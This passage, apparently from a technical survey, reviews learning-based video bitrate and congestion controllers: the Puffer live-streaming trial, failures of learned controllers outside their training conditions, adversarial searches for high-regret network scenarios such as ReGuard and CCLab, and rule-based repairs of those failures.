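Puffer is a free website, run by researchers at Stanford University, that streams live television in the United States. They chose live television because it would attract enough viewers for an experiment, and a US law lets non-profit organizations retransmit broadcasts without charge. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) describes its first year. Puffer randomly assigned each visit to a bitrate controller, and viewers did not know which one they had. The controllers ran on the server, so everyone used the same simple player. Between January 2019 and February 2020, Puffer streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 registered users, whom the researchers recruited partly through advertisements and paid online tasks.

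The main comparison ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered five controllers. Besides BBA, Pensieve and RobustMPC, it included MPC-HM, which is RobustMPC without the lowered speed prediction, and Fugu, a new design by Yan and colleagues. They excluded streams that played for less than four seconds and a few with technical faults, leaving 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of data. They measured picture quality in decibels using structural similarity (SSIM), which compares each compressed chunk with the original.

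| Controller | Share of time stalled (%) | Average visit (minutes) | Picture quality (SSIM, dB) | Change in quality between chunks (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustMPC | 0.12 | 31.0 | 16.01 | 0.98 |
| Fugu | 0.13 | 33.6 | 16.64 | 0.74 |
| Pensieve | 0.17 | 31.6 | 16.26 | 1.05 |
| BBA | 0.19 | 32.1 | 16.56 | 1.11 |
| MPC-HM | 0.22 | 30.8 | 16.61 | 0.79 |

Only Fugu did better than BBA on both stalls and picture quality. Pensieve stalled slightly less than BBA but delivered a worse picture, and RobustMPC had the fewest stalls and the worst picture of all. BBA did surprisingly well, given that researchers had mostly used it as a baseline to beat. Pensieve had beaten it in Mao and colleagues' 2017 tests. Yan and colleagues also built an emulation similar to the one in that work, using the same kind of American broadband traces. In the emulation, Pensieve stalled least and MPC-HM had the best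 picture, but this ranking did not hold on the live site.

Connection speeds on Puffer differed markedly from those in Pensieve's training traces, which could explain its result. To test this, Yan and colleagues trained a new copy on traces from Puffer and ran it for a month in early 2020. It did better than the original but still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu, so more representative traces were not enough to close the gap. One possible reason is the bias that Alomar and colleagues later demonstrated, since a simulator that replays Puffer's traces still assumes that the player's choices do not affect throughput.

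The comparison was also somewhat unfair to Pensieve, which maximizes bitrate, whereas the other four controllers had access to the SSIM of every available version of a chunk. Pensieve had the second-highest average bitrate, after BBA. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a version of Pensieve that used SSIM might do better, and that Pensieve could still be useful for similar, pre-recorded videos on familiar networks.

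### Why so much video left so much doubt

Stalls are rare. Only 24,328 of the 637,189 streams (4%) had any, and the stalls together lasted 7.9 days out of 13.1 years. Connections slower than 6 Mbps accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of stalls. A controller's stall rate therefore depends on a small minority of its streams.

Throughput and watch times are also heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are common enough to affect the total substantially. One person who watches for ten hours on a failing connection can noticeably raise a controller's stall rate, and which controller that person gets is random.

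Yan and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate the effect of chance. They repeatedly drew simulated sets of streams from each controller's data, recalculated the stall rate each time and measured the spread of the results. Even with at least two and a half years of video per controller, the 95% confidence intervals were between ±13% and ±21% of the measured rate. At ±13%, Pensieve's stall rate could be from 0.15% to 0.19%, and BBA's from 0.17% to 0.21%. These ranges overlap, so the trial data are not enough to tell which of the two stalls less.

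Earlier papers reported improvements of 10–15%, 3–14% and 12–25% from traces or from live tests that lasted hours or days. Yan and colleagues estimate that it takes about two years of video to reliably distinguish two controllers whose true performance differs by 15%. Puffer, with about 60 people watching at a time, needs twelve days to collect that much. YouTube, which Yan and colleagues believe has more than 60 million streams running at any moment, would need about a second. For a service of that size, the greater danger is systematic error, such as interference between the two test groups.

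The same noise makes it hard to train a controller like Pensieve on live users, because random differences between streams hide the small effect of a slightly different action.

### A neural predictor inside a planner

Fugu uses a neural network only to predict how long a chunk will take to arrive. A conventional planner, the same one as in MPC-HM, then chooses the bitrate. This division makes live data much easier to use, because the server can measure how long each chunk took and train the network on the correct answer. Training on correct answers is called supervised learning, and it doesn't require a simulator.

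The network takes as input the sizes and download times of the last eight chunks, the size of the chunk being considered, and several of the server's measurements of the connection, including the congestion window and round-trip time. It outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time, from under a quarter of a second to more than 9.75 seconds. Five such networks cover the next five chunks. The planner then picks the sequence of chunks with the highest expected score. Each second of stalling lowers the score as much as losing 100 decibels of picture quality.

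Using probabilities changes which chunks the planner requests. Suppose there are four seconds of video in the buffer, and a high-quality chunk has a 90% chance of arriving in one second and a 10% chance of taking six. A planner that used only the most likely time would predict no stall and request the chunk. Fugu's planner would calculate an expected stall of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 seconds, a penalty of 20 points, which far exceeds the few decibels the better picture could add. When Yan and colleagues deployed a version without the probabilities, it stalled five times as much as Fugu. A version that replaced the neural network with a linear formula stalled 2.5 times as much.

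The source of the training data mattered at least as much as the design. Yan and colleagues trained another copy of Fugu in emulation on the American broadband traces and tested it with live viewers. It did far worse than every other controller in the trial.

Viewers with Fugu also stayed on the site 5–9% longer on average. The whole difference came from people who watched for more than three hours, and Yan and colleagues could not explain it. They also could not say whether Fugu would work as well from a server in another location.

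### Puffer after 2020

Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day on the previous two weeks of data, in case conditions changed. In their tests, versions up to 11 months old did just as well. In *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning*, Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever (2024) examined almost 900 days of Puffer data and found that daily retraining had improved picture quality by only 0.17% and reduced stalls by about 4%. In some months the retrained version stalled half as much as one frozen in February 2019, and in others twice as much.

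Their explanation is that Fugu learned from random samples. Most streams are alike, so a random sample contains many ordinary downloads and very few of the unusual ones that lead to stalls. Their alternative, Memento, groups samples by similarity and tends to discard those with many close neighbours, so rare cases remain. It retrains only when the stored samples cover enough new cases. Over 292 days on Puffer, streams using a predictor trained this way stalled 14% less than those using the frozen version, with picture quality about 0.14% lower, and the predictor needed retraining only seven times. Each version streamed about 10.8 years of video, roughly four times the data per controller in the original trial. That is enough to make a 14% difference credible, though on some days the frozen version stalled much less.

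Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025) make a more basic criticism in *Into the Wild*, which is that Puffer has a single server, in Stanford, and admits only viewers in the United States. They also suspect survivorship bias, because people whose video keeps freezing are less likely to come back. The version of Fugu that was left unchanged stalled about 50% less in February 2025 than in February 2019. The loss of these viewers could explain the drop, as could six years of improvement in American Internet connections.

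Hoffman and colleagues built a test platform, ABR-Arena, with servers in São Paulo, Zurich, Mumbai and Ohio. Between February and June 2025 they streamed 510 hours of video to 11,156 people in 93 countries. They paid the viewers through an online marketplace, so viewers had no reason to leave over a poor connection. They tested BBA, the frozen Fugu and two newer neural controllers, Maguro and Unagi, both trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replayed Puffer traces.

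On Puffer, Maguro and Unagi had the best results of any controllers, and BBA did worse than both of them and Fugu. In ABR-Arena, Maguro's stall rate was 277% higher than Fugu's, and Unagi's was 265% higher. BBA stalled about as little as Fugu but had worse picture quality. In São Paulo, the hardest location, Maguro and Unagi each spent more than 3% of the time stalled. Fugu's stall rate varied less between locations, but was still 86% higher in São Paulo than in Ohio.

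The data set's 510 hours are far too few, by Puffer's standards, to detect a 15% difference, and only 20 of them came from Mumbai. Sessions averaged under three minutes, which gives the start of a video more weight than it has in normal viewing. But Maguro and Unagi stalled more than three and a half times as much as Fugu, a much larger gap than those that were hard to measure on Puffer. This is good evidence that a lead on one real network may not carry over to another, but weaker evidence of how large the loss is in any one region.

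### Congestion controllers outside their training range

The most systematic evidence on congestion control comes from emulation. Mazilu and colleagues chose it because live tests are hard to repeat and simulations depart too far from real systems. They ran 6,270 flows over 404 hours, repeating most experiments five times. The learned schemes they tested were Orca, Sage, Astraea and PCC Vivace. PCC Vivace has no neural network and adjusts its rate by continual small trials.

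Astraea shows most clearly how a learned behaviour can fail outside the training range. Its designers trained it on round-trip times of 10 to 140 milliseconds. On a 100 Mbps link, two Astraea flows shared bandwidth almost equally within that range, but their shares became less equal when both had round-trip times of 160 to 200 milliseconds. With four flows at 200 milliseconds, each quickly settled at a stable rate, but the first to start kept far more bandwidth than the others. Astraea still used the links efficiently, so a test that measured only throughput and delay would not have revealed the unfairness.

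Sage was not trained on very small queues. Mazilu and colleagues tested it alongside a varying number of Cubic flows on a link whose queue held only a fifth of the bandwidth-delay product. Sage got from about 1 to about 100 times the throughput of the average Cubic flow. It shared bandwidth more evenly and predictably on links with the larger queues it had trained on. Orca also starved Cubic on the small queue. BBRv3, which is not a neural controller, was unfair to Cubic too, taking two to three times the throughput of the average Cubic flow.

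The largest failures came when the path changed during a flow. Mazilu and colleagues ran one flow for 300 seconds, and every ten seconds the emulator drew a new bandwidth between 1 and 100 Mbps and a new round-trip time between 20 and 200 milliseconds. They repeated the experiment 50 times. Cubic followed the available bandwidth best, with BBRv3 close behind. Astraea achieved less than half of the optimum, and Sage did worst.

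The likely cause for both Orca and Astraea is that they compare the current delay with the lowest they have measured on the connection. If traffic moves from a 20-millisecond route to a 120-millisecond one, the extra 100 milliseconds look the same as delay from a long queue, so the controller slows down even though the link is empty. Routes can change like this on any network, and they change constantly on low-orbit satellite networks because the satellites move. Sage's training traces included a few fixed jumps in bandwidth but no changes in round-trip time.

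Heuristics also have limits. When Mazilu and colleagues varied random packet loss between 0 and 5% instead of varying the round-trip time, the neural controllers still performed well, but the rates of Cubic and BBRv3 collapsed. They traced BBRv3's collapse to a threshold in its design, 2% loss, above which it holds back its sending. An operator can look up that threshold before deployment, but has to find a neural controller's corresponding limits through tests like these.

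### Making fairness carry over to new links

Tian, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury* that Astraea's problem has a structural cause. Flows can reach equal shares only if large ones give up bandwidth to small ones, so a neural network needs some indication of how large its own flow is. Astraea gets this from throughput measurements. It was trained on links of up to 100 Mbps, so on a 350 Mbps link the measurements fall far outside its training range and its behaviour becomes unpredictable. When Tian and colleagues removed throughput from Astraea's inputs and retrained the network, it hardly learned to share even on familiar links.

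Their own controller, Jury, takes the decision about fairness out of the neural network. The network's only inputs are changes in round-trip time and in packet loss. These depend on the queue at the bottleneck, so all flows that share the queue should get roughly the same inputs and therefore the same outputs. The output is a range of possible adjustments, with a midpoint μ and a radius δ. Ordinary code then picks a point in the range:

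adjustment = μ + (1 − 2 × share) × δ

Here "share" is the fraction of the link that the flow occupies. Jury estimates it from how throughput responds when the flow changes its own rate. If the sending rate is multiplied by a and throughput then grows by a factor g, the estimate is

share = (a − g) / (g × (a − 1))

For example, two flows might fill a 100 Mbps link, one with 20 Mbps and the other with 80. If the small flow raises its sending rate by 10% while the other holds steady, its throughput grows by 7.8%, because most of the competing packets come from the other flow. The large flow gains only 1.9% from the same increase, because most of the competing packets are its own. From these figures, the formula recovers shares of 0.2 and 0.8. With μ = 0 and δ = 0.5, the small flow's adjustment is +0.3 and the large flow's is −0.3. Jury converts these into rate changes of about +0.75% and −0.75%,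 then repeats the measurement and adjustment until the shares are equal. The calculation does not depend on the link's absolute speed.

Tian and colleagues trained Jury and the neural schemes they compared it with on links of 20 to 100 Mbps. They then ran three flows using the same scheme together in 60 tests, at speeds of up to 400 Mbps and with longer delays and more random loss than in training. Jury's average score on Jain's fairness index was 0.94, and its fifth percentile was 0.82, both the highest of any scheme tested. Three flows that steadily held 55%, 23% and 22% of the link would score about 0.82.

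The fairness index can make a substantial imbalance look minor, since two flows that split a link two to one score 0.90. Orca's average of 0.91 therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Mazilu and colleagues' finding that one Orca flow often took more than twice as much bandwidth as another.

Jury also worked far outside its training range in other respects. It used more than 75% of the capacity of an emulated satellite link with an 800-millisecond round trip, and on a 10 Gbps connection it matched BBR's throughput with less delay. Its fairness derivation, however, assumes a full link on which the other senders keep their rates constant while one flow tests its share. The derivation also leaves out jitter, which Jury handles only by smoothing its measurements and clipping extreme values. It applies only between Jury flows, and Tian and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee how Jury will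 treat Cubic on unfamiliar networks.

### Why generalization theory gives no guarantee

Statistics does offer guarantees about untested cases. Suppose every session gets a score between 0 and 1, and an operator tests a finished controller on n independent sessions drawn at random from the conditions it will face in use. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured average is then within √(ln(2/p) / 2n) of the true average with probability at least 1 − p. For 10,000 sessions and p = 0.05, the margin is 0.014. Generalization theory in machine learning extends such bounds to scores on the training data, with a wider margin because training selected the controller to do well on that data.

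These bounds hold only if the test sessions come from the same distribution as the sessions in use. If a tenth of next year's viewers use a kind of network that was absent from the test, the bounds don't limit how badly those viewers fare. The average could then drop by almost 0.1, about seven times the stated margin, without contradicting the theorem.

Dietmüller and colleagues distinguish two ways conditions change. In covariate shift, new traffic patterns appear or old ones become more or less common, for example when people start streaming over satellites. In concept drift, the same measurements come to mean something different, for example when operators deploy a new congestion controller beneath the video player. A move to a new access technology can be a large change. In the ReForge study, Pensieve trained on 3G traces scored 1.18 on a 5G data set, while RobustMPC scored 3.81.

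A controller can also change the conditions it runs in. A bitrate choice affects the throughput that the player measures next, so even a perfect sample of sessions recorded under the old controller does not represent the conditions the new one will face. Similarly, a congestion controller that works well among Cubic flows will compete with more copies of itself on shared links as its operator deploys it more widely.

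Tian and colleagues note that no general theorem covers the difference between training and use in reinforcement learning, because that difference depends on the task. Jury's designers instead relied on the fact that flows in the same queue experience the same congestion, whatever the link's speed.

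## Searching for avoidable failures and correcting them

Traces recorded on real networks contain only the conditions that occurred during recording, so they can miss cases where a controller performs badly. An engineer can search for such cases with a program that generates a sequence of network conditions, runs the controller on it, and keeps changing the sequence to make the outcome worse. Whether the search finds anything useful depends on how the program measures "worse".

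### Why a low score proves little

A program that searches only for the network conditions where a controller scores lowest will tend to find links that carry almost no data. Every controller scores badly on such links, so the result doesn't reveal a fault in any particular one.

Suppose a player has four seconds of video left and must request the next four-second chunk. On a 0.1 Mbps link, even the 300 kbps version takes 12 seconds to arrive, so the player stalls for eight. Its linear QoE score, leaving out the penalty for quality changes, is 0.3 − 4.3 × 8 = −34.1, and no other choice would score higher. On a 0.5 Mbps link, a player that requests the 1,200 kbps version waits 9.6 seconds, stalls for 5.6 and scores −22.9. The 300 kbps version would have arrived in 2.4 seconds, with no stall and a score of 0.3.

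The player scored worse at 0.1 Mbps than at 0.5 Mbps, but it made a mistake only at 0.5 Mbps. A controller's regret is the gap between its score and the best score achievable under the same conditions. The player's regret was 23.2 points at 0.5 Mbps and zero at 0.1 Mbps.

In *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to generate conditions in which a video or congestion controller does badly although good performance is feasible. In *CC-Fuzz*, Ray and Seshan (2022) used a genetic algorithm to select and recombine the most damaging traces, and found a bug that made BBR stall permanently. In *GENET*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found that neural controllers did better on average than heuristics such as BBR and RobustMPC, but worse in a substantial fraction of the test conditions. They trained the controllers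 further on the conditions with the largest shortfalls.

Heuristics have avoidable failures too. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) ran a genetic search against the 17 congestion control algorithms in the Linux kernel, using each of the others as the reference, and found at least one substantial weakness in every algorithm. The search found a large gap between BBR and only 6 of the 16 possible references when throughput and delay were weighted equally. Comparing a controller with a reference that does badly in the same conditions won't reveal the problem, which is a reason to compare with several heuristics at once.

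### How ReGuard searches

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, built a program, ReGuard, that searches for high regret and then corrects the failures it finds. It doesn't need a mathematical model of the controller or the network, because it runs both. For a scenario e, which is a sequence of network conditions over time, the regret of a controller π is

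R(e) = J(π*; e) − J(π; e)

Here J is the total reward a controller can expect over the scenario, and π* is the best policy for that scenario. The search repeats four steps:

1. An engineer defines the feasible scenarios, for instance by capping packet loss at 0.01% or limiting how fast the link's capacity may change.
2. A reinforcement-learning agent, separate from the controller under test, observes how that controller is doing and chooses the network conditions for the next interval.
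3. ReGuard runs the controller and a set of reference policies under exactly the same conditions.
4. It subtracts the controller's reward from that of the best reference, and the agent receives the difference as its own reward.

Over many scenarios, the agent learns to produce conditions in which the controller does badly and a reference does well.

The references stand in for π*, which nobody can compute for every scenario. For Sage, they are BBR, Cubic and NewReno, an older heuristic that reacts to loss. No heuristic is best everywhere, so the best of the three in each scenario is a stronger reference than any one of them. Each controller runs in its own copy of an emulator, so its packets can't fill another's queue, and the links change at the same moment in every copy. The reward is 0.60 × throughput + 0.25 × delay score − 0.15 × loss. Throughput is a share of the link's capacity, the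 delay score is the base round-trip time divided by the current one, and every term lies between 0 and 1. Hè and colleagues left fairness between flows for later work.

The tests also covered Pensieve and Park. Park is a neural network that assigns computing jobs to ten servers of different speeds. Its references are three simple rules, such as sending each job to the server that would finish it soonest. The reference for Pensieve is a planner that tries every sequence of bitrates for the next few chunks, using the exact future bandwidth. Real players don't have this information, so part of Pensieve's measured regret may be unavoidable.

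Hè and colleagues describe the programs by Gilad and colleagues and by Ahmed and colleagues as searches for low raw reward. However, Ahmed's group, which includes all five people who wrote the 2019 paper, describes both programs as measuring a shortfall from a reference. ReGuard's main additions are therefore the set of references, a bound on the result and the repair.

### What the bound means

The bound relates the scenario that the search returns to the worst one in the feasible set:

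R(found) ≥ max R − ε − δ

The term ε is the search error, meaning how far the returned scenario falls short of the highest regret that the search could have measured with its references. The term δ is the reference error, meaning how far the best reference falls short of the true optimum in the worst scenario. If R̂ is regret measured against the references, the proof takes three steps:

- R(found) ≥ R̂(found), because the true optimum is at least as good as any reference.
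- R̂(found) ≥ R̂(worst) − ε, by the definition of ε.
- R̂(worst) ≥ R(worst) − δ, by the definition of δ.

If the search measured a regret of 0.40, and ε were 0.05 and δ 0.10, the worst regret in the feasible set could be at most 0.55. But nobody knows ε or δ. To calculate ε, an engineer would need to know the highest measurable regret, which the search is meant to find. Hè and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is conditional and that they don't claim any particular learning algorithm achieves a small ε.

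Like any test, the search can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. A scenario with high regret proves that the worst case is at least that bad, and an engineer can replay it. If the search finds only low regret, it may have missed the bad scenarios, the references may have failed in the same scenarios as the controller, or the failures may lie outside the conditions that the engineer allowed.

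Even measured scores need retesting, because emulated runs vary by chance and the highest of several hundred scores is probably due in part to luck. Ahmed and colleagues found that the top-scoring scenario did significantly less damage, on average, when they reran it. They now reserve the last tenth of the time for rerunning the best 25 scenarios and repeatedly discarding the weaker half.

### What the search found

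In the scenarios that ReGuard found, Sage fell an average of 63.8% short of its best reference, compared with 1.7% on ordinary traces. Park fell 43.5% short, compared with 0.3%. Hè and colleagues summarize the performance loss for all three controllers as 43–64%, but that range describes only these two. For Pensieve, they report the logarithm of the gap, because long stalls can make the gap itself enormous. The logarithm averaged 4.84, compared with 1.09 on ordinary traces.

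A value of 4.84 corresponds to about 69,000 QoE points, the penalty for 16,000 seconds of stalling. In the most extreme mismatch, Pensieve requested a chunk at 4,300 kbps while the connection was running at 0.001 Mbps. At that speed, a four-second chunk takes about 4.8 hours to download, and even the 300 kbps version takes 20 minutes. The regret is huge, but no viewer would have waited for either version. Measuring regret is therefore not enough to rule out nearly dead links, so an engineer also has to exclude them from the feasible set.

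Pensieve still shows a consistent fault in these scenarios. While bandwidth was scarce, it requested bitrates of at least 1,200 kbps for 10.4% of chunks, compared with 0.04% for the planner. Pensieve kept making these requests even after several recent downloads had been very slow.

Sage's most striking failure came on a fast link with intermittent packet loss. BBR kept the link nearly full, while Sage cut its sending rate sharply after the losses and achieved 94% less throughput than BBR. The 94% figure covers throughput in one scenario, whereas the 63.8% is an average over many scenarios and also includes delay and loss.

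Sage also recovered slowly from sudden drops in bandwidth. In one 50-second scenario, the link fell from 150 to 5 Mbps, and Sage cut its congestion window from 261 packets to 11. If the round trip takes 80 milliseconds, about 33 packets in flight are enough to fill a 5 Mbps link, so a deep cut is reasonable while the drop lasts. But when the link returned to 150 Mbps after the longest drop, Sage took 1.85 seconds to raise its window above 100 packets, while BBR exceeded 1,000 within 0.95 seconds.

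An operator could have discovered that Sage had a problem without ReGuard, because scenarios with randomly chosen conditions produced an average gap of 40.7%. The guided search was more valuable for Park, where the best alternative method found a gap of only 7.1%.

### Why fine-tuning hurt normal performance

Hè and colleagues fine-tuned all three controllers by training them further on the failure scenarios they had found. They also retrained the controllers with the method of Xia and colleagues. In the lossy scenario, neither approach raised Sage's throughput to the achievable level, and both reduced its throughput on a benchmark where the original had done well.

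On ordinary traces, retraining increased the gap by up to 24% for Pensieve and 81% for Park. Sage's gap became about 15 times as large, which would raise it from 1.7% to roughly 25%. Hè and colleagues attribute this to the shared weights, because an update that makes Sage send more after losses on one kind of link also changes its decisions on links where it had no problem.

### Turning failures into rules

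ReGuard adds rules that change some of the network's decisions without changing its weights. In each high-regret scenario, it compares the controller with the successful reference and labels each state the controller passed through as "back off", "push harder" or, when the comparison is unclear, "abstain". A rule-learning program then looks for combinations of measurements that go with each label and expresses them as thresholds based on ordinary traces, such as "in the lowest 10% of normal throughput".

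One of the rules for Pensieve limits the next chunk to 300 kbps if four conditions hold:

- Throughput three downloads ago was in the lowest 25% of its normal range.
- Throughput two downloads ago was in the lowest 10%.
- The latest download time was in the highest 5%.
- The 1,200 kbps version of the next chunk is larger than the smallest 10% of such chunks.

Suppose the corresponding thresholds are 1.0 Mbps, 0.6 Mbps, 6 seconds and 0.5 megabytes. A player measures 0.8 Mbps, then 0.4 Mbps, and its latest chunk takes 9 seconds to arrive. The next chunk is 0.6 megabytes at 1,200 kbps, so all four conditions hold. If Pensieve gives 1,200 kbps the highest probability, the rule overrides it and the player requests 300 kbps. With 4 seconds of video in the buffer and a 0.4 Mbps connection, the smaller chunk arrives in 3 seconds without a stall. The larger one would have taken 12 seconds and stalled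 playback for 8, a penalty of 34.4 points. If the latest chunk had taken 5 seconds to arrive, the rule would not have applied and the player would have requested 1,200 kbps.

An engineer can review such a rule before using it. For example, the chunk-size condition holds for about nine chunks in ten, so it excludes few of them. The rule also gives the viewer a needlessly poor picture if the connection recovers just after the slow download.

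A rule for Sage deserves more suspicion. It raises the sending rate when loss has just surged, the round-trip time is in the lowest quarter of its normal range and the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth. On a link that drops packets at random, this corrects Sage's overreaction to loss. But a congested link with a very short queue can produce the same measurements, because the queue overflows before delay builds up. The rule would then add traffic to an overloaded link. It also breaks the monotonicity requirement that more packet loss must never raise the sending rate, because a rise in loss can trigger it. Tests with one flow at a time would not expose this problem. A reader can find it because the rule is explicit, but the same behaviour would be much harder to notice in retrained weights.

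The first set of rules closed 85% of the gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park. It also reduced the small gaps on ordinary traces by 19% to 36%. The benefit varied on scenarios from other search methods. For Sage, the rules closed 90% of the gap on scenarios from the 2019 method and 99% on those from the method of Xia and colleagues. For Pensieve, they closed 75% on random scenarios but only 22% on those from Indago, a method that trains a second model to predict failures.

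Hè and colleagues then searched for failures of the protected controllers, added the new cases to the old and relearned the rules. The average gap for Sage fell from 63.8% to 15.3% after one round and 3.8% after two, and a third round made almost no difference. These figures measure only what the same kind of search still found, so a different search might find more. The rules are quick to check, and Sage's decisions took about half of the 10 milliseconds available with them, compared with 41% before. Other ways of limiting a controller at run time don't depend on having found the failure first.

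### The case that learned controllers are more robust

Chen and colleagues' conclusion appears to contradict these findings. Their testing program, CCLab, trains an adversary against each congestion controller, and the learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, lost less performance than the hand-written ones. Canopy builds on Orca and uses formal verification during training.

In one set of tests, the adversary left the network unchanged and distorted the measurement of the shortest round-trip time, which all four tested controllers use. With errors of up to 50% in either direction, Canopy's use of the link fell by 3 percentage points, Orca's by 8, Vegas's by about 10 and BBR's by 15. With errors of up to 5%, only BBR's fell by more than one point. On recorded cellular traces, errors of up to 50% reduced link use by 1 point for Canopy, 4 for Orca, 7 for BBR and 11 for Vegas.

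Chen and colleagues first rewarded the adversary for lowering a combined score of throughput, loss and delay. Under this reward, Orca and Canopy mainly suffered longer queues, while BBR and Vegas used less of the link but also had shorter queues, which may be just another trade-off. The final version rewards the adversary for reducing use of the link and penalizes it if queuing delay falls below its normal level.

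In another set of tests, the adversary controlled the link's bandwidth, between 1 and 96 Mbps. Without further limits, it switched back and forth between the extremes, so Chen and colleagues capped the average change per step at 48 Mbps, which still allows large swings. They kept the most damaging trace for each of six controllers and ran every controller on all six traces. As a baseline, they used random traces with the same limits.

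| Controller | Use of the link on random traces (%) | Lowest use on the six adverse traces (%) | Drop (points) | Largest shortfall from the best controller on the same trace (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 89.7 | 82.7 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Orca | 95.6 | 83.5 | 12.1 | 10.4 |
| Vegas | 65.2 | 48.4 | 16.7 | 42.5 |
| Illinois | 98.7 | 80.3 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| Cubic | 94.5 | 75.7 | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| LP | 85.6 | 56.0 | 29.6 | 34.2 |

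The learned controllers dropped by 7 and 12 points and the four heuristics by 17 to 30, which supports the conclusion of Chen and colleagues. LP did worst, but it was designed for background transfers that give way to other traffic. Because it reacts to accumulated delay, the queue left by repeated bursts of bandwidth made it slow down even when capacity was available.

The last column comes closer to measuring regret because it compares controllers on the same trace, and the advantage looks smaller there. On the trace built against Orca, Orca used 85.5% of the link, while Cubic and Illinois used more than 95%. In the last column, Orca is about level with Illinois, a heuristic that reacts to both loss and delay, and Canopy still does best. The comparison leaves out queuing delay, which puts Vegas at a disadvantage because it is designed to give up some throughput to keep queues short.

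On the trace built against Canopy, Orca and Canopy made far larger adjustments to their congestion windows than any of the heuristics did. Chen and colleagues had suspected that learned controllers were more robust because they adjusted their windows more smoothly. They now attribute the robustness to quick reactions, which let the window follow the available bandwidth. Plots of Orca and Cubic on the same trace fit this explanation, but an experiment that slowed Orca's reactions would test it better.

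### How far the two results conflict

The two studies have little in common beyond the use of a trained adversary.

| | ReGuard | CCLab |
|---|---|---|
| Learned congestion controllers | Sage | Orca and Canopy |
| Role of the heuristics | References only (BBR, Cubic and NewReno) | Targets, like the learned controllers (BBR, Vegas, Cubic, Illinois and LP) |
| Baseline | The best heuristic in the same scenario | The controller's own result with correct readings or on random traces |
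| What the adversary could change | Bandwidth and, in some runs, packet loss and delay | Readings of the shortest round-trip time, or bandwidth |
| What counted as performance | Throughput, delay and loss combined | Use of the link, without a fall in queuing delay |

A result for Orca may not apply to Sage, and vice versa, because Orca contains a heuristic, Cubic, and Sage has none. Neither study tested both controllers.

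The permitted disturbances also excluded some conditions known to cause failures. Sage's 94% shortfall occurred with intermittent packet loss, which the CCLab adversary could not add. The adversary also could not change the path's delay, and such a change probably caused Orca's trouble in the tests by Mazilu and colleagues. After a move from a 20-millisecond route to a 120-millisecond one, the shortest recorded delay is only a sixth of the correct value, a much larger error than the 50% that Chen and colleagues allowed.

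Hè and colleagues did not run their search on the heuristics, so their results can't show whether Sage's worst case is worse than BBR's or Cubic's. The search by Ahmed and colleagues suggests that Sage's may not be worse. When performance was measured by throughput alone, BBR fell more than 80% behind every reference, and Vegas more than 90%. BBR's result came from a bug in the Linux kernel. When a path's delay dropped suddenly, later packets overtook earlier ones, and the sender resent a packet that had not been lost. The receiving code then stopped updating its acknowledgements correctly, and BBR stopped sending until a timer expired. The bug did not appear in a newer kernel, but the search still found conditions in which BBR's first and third versions did much worse than Cubic.

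The results are therefore compatible. Sage has large avoidable failures, and Orca and Canopy withstand one kind of bandwidth variation better than four heuristics do. Neither result shows that learned controllers in general are fragile or robust. To decide whether to approve a controller, the operator would need to run the same search, with the same limits, on both that controller and the heuristic it would replace.

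### Retraining on adverse traces

Chen and colleagues also trained the existing Orca network further on a mix of ordinary and adverse traces. Each time the training program switched traces, it had a 20% chance of choosing an adverse one. On the trace built against the original Orca, use of the link rose from 85.5% to 91.7%, above Canopy's 86.7%, and queuing delay fell from 61.5 to 57.8 milliseconds.

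Throughput on ordinary networks changed little. Link utilization fell by about one percentage point on random traces and rose by about one on a standard set of synthetic traces. But queuing delay on the synthetic traces rose by almost half, from 14.2 to 21.0 milliseconds, which people on a video call might mind more than the change in throughput.

The result also depended heavily on the share of adverse traces in the training mixture. With 10%, the retrained Orca did worse than the original on both random and adverse traces. With 50%, use of the link on random traces fell from 95.6% to 69.6%, and with 80% it fell to 33.7%. For the chosen 20%, the paper reports two different figures for random traces, 94.7% in the main results and 90.8% in the comparison of mixtures. A team that copied the method would have to test each retrained network under ordinary conditions before using it.

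The mix of training traces may help explain why fine-tuning harmed Sage so much. Hè and colleagues fine-tuned it on difficult scenarios, and the sets they list for this include no ordinary traces. When Chen and colleagues trained Orca on adverse traces alone, its use of the link fell to 34.2% on random traces and 57.2% on the adverse trace. Sage might have kept more of its normal performance with a better mix of ordinary and difficult traces, though nobody has tested this.

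The improvement to 91.7% was measured on a trace that exploited the original network's weaknesses. Retraining produces a new network, which may have weaknesses of its own, so the search has to start again.

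## Explaining the controller's decisions

A search can find network conditions in which a controller fails, but to correct the failure, an engineer also needs to know what led to it. Many explanation methods train a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the neural network and that people can read. Others predict the consequences of each possible decision.

### A low bitrate while the buffer recovers

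Gelato is a neural bitrate controller for Puffer, the live-television site. Its inputs include the quality, size and transmission time of recent chunks, the buffer level, and the sizes and qualities of upcoming chunks. *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines a state in which Gelato picks a low bitrate even though the buffer is recovering and an operator would expect a medium one. The time needed to send a two-second chunk had risen from one second to three, then fallen to two. Each chunk that takes three seconds to send drains the buffer by one second. The low bitrate may therefore be a sensible precaution, or it may be unnecessary now that the connection is improving.

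With a heuristic, the operator could answer the question by calculation. BBA's choice depends only on the buffer level, while RobustMPC's depends mainly on the last five downloads. If those five chunks held 2 megabits each and took 1, 1, 3, 3 and 2 seconds, their harmonic mean speed would be 1 Mbps, and RobustMPC would lower that further because it had failed to predict the slow downloads. An engineer could repeat the calculation without the two three-second downloads to see which bitrate RobustMPC would have picked.

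### Copying the network into a decision tree

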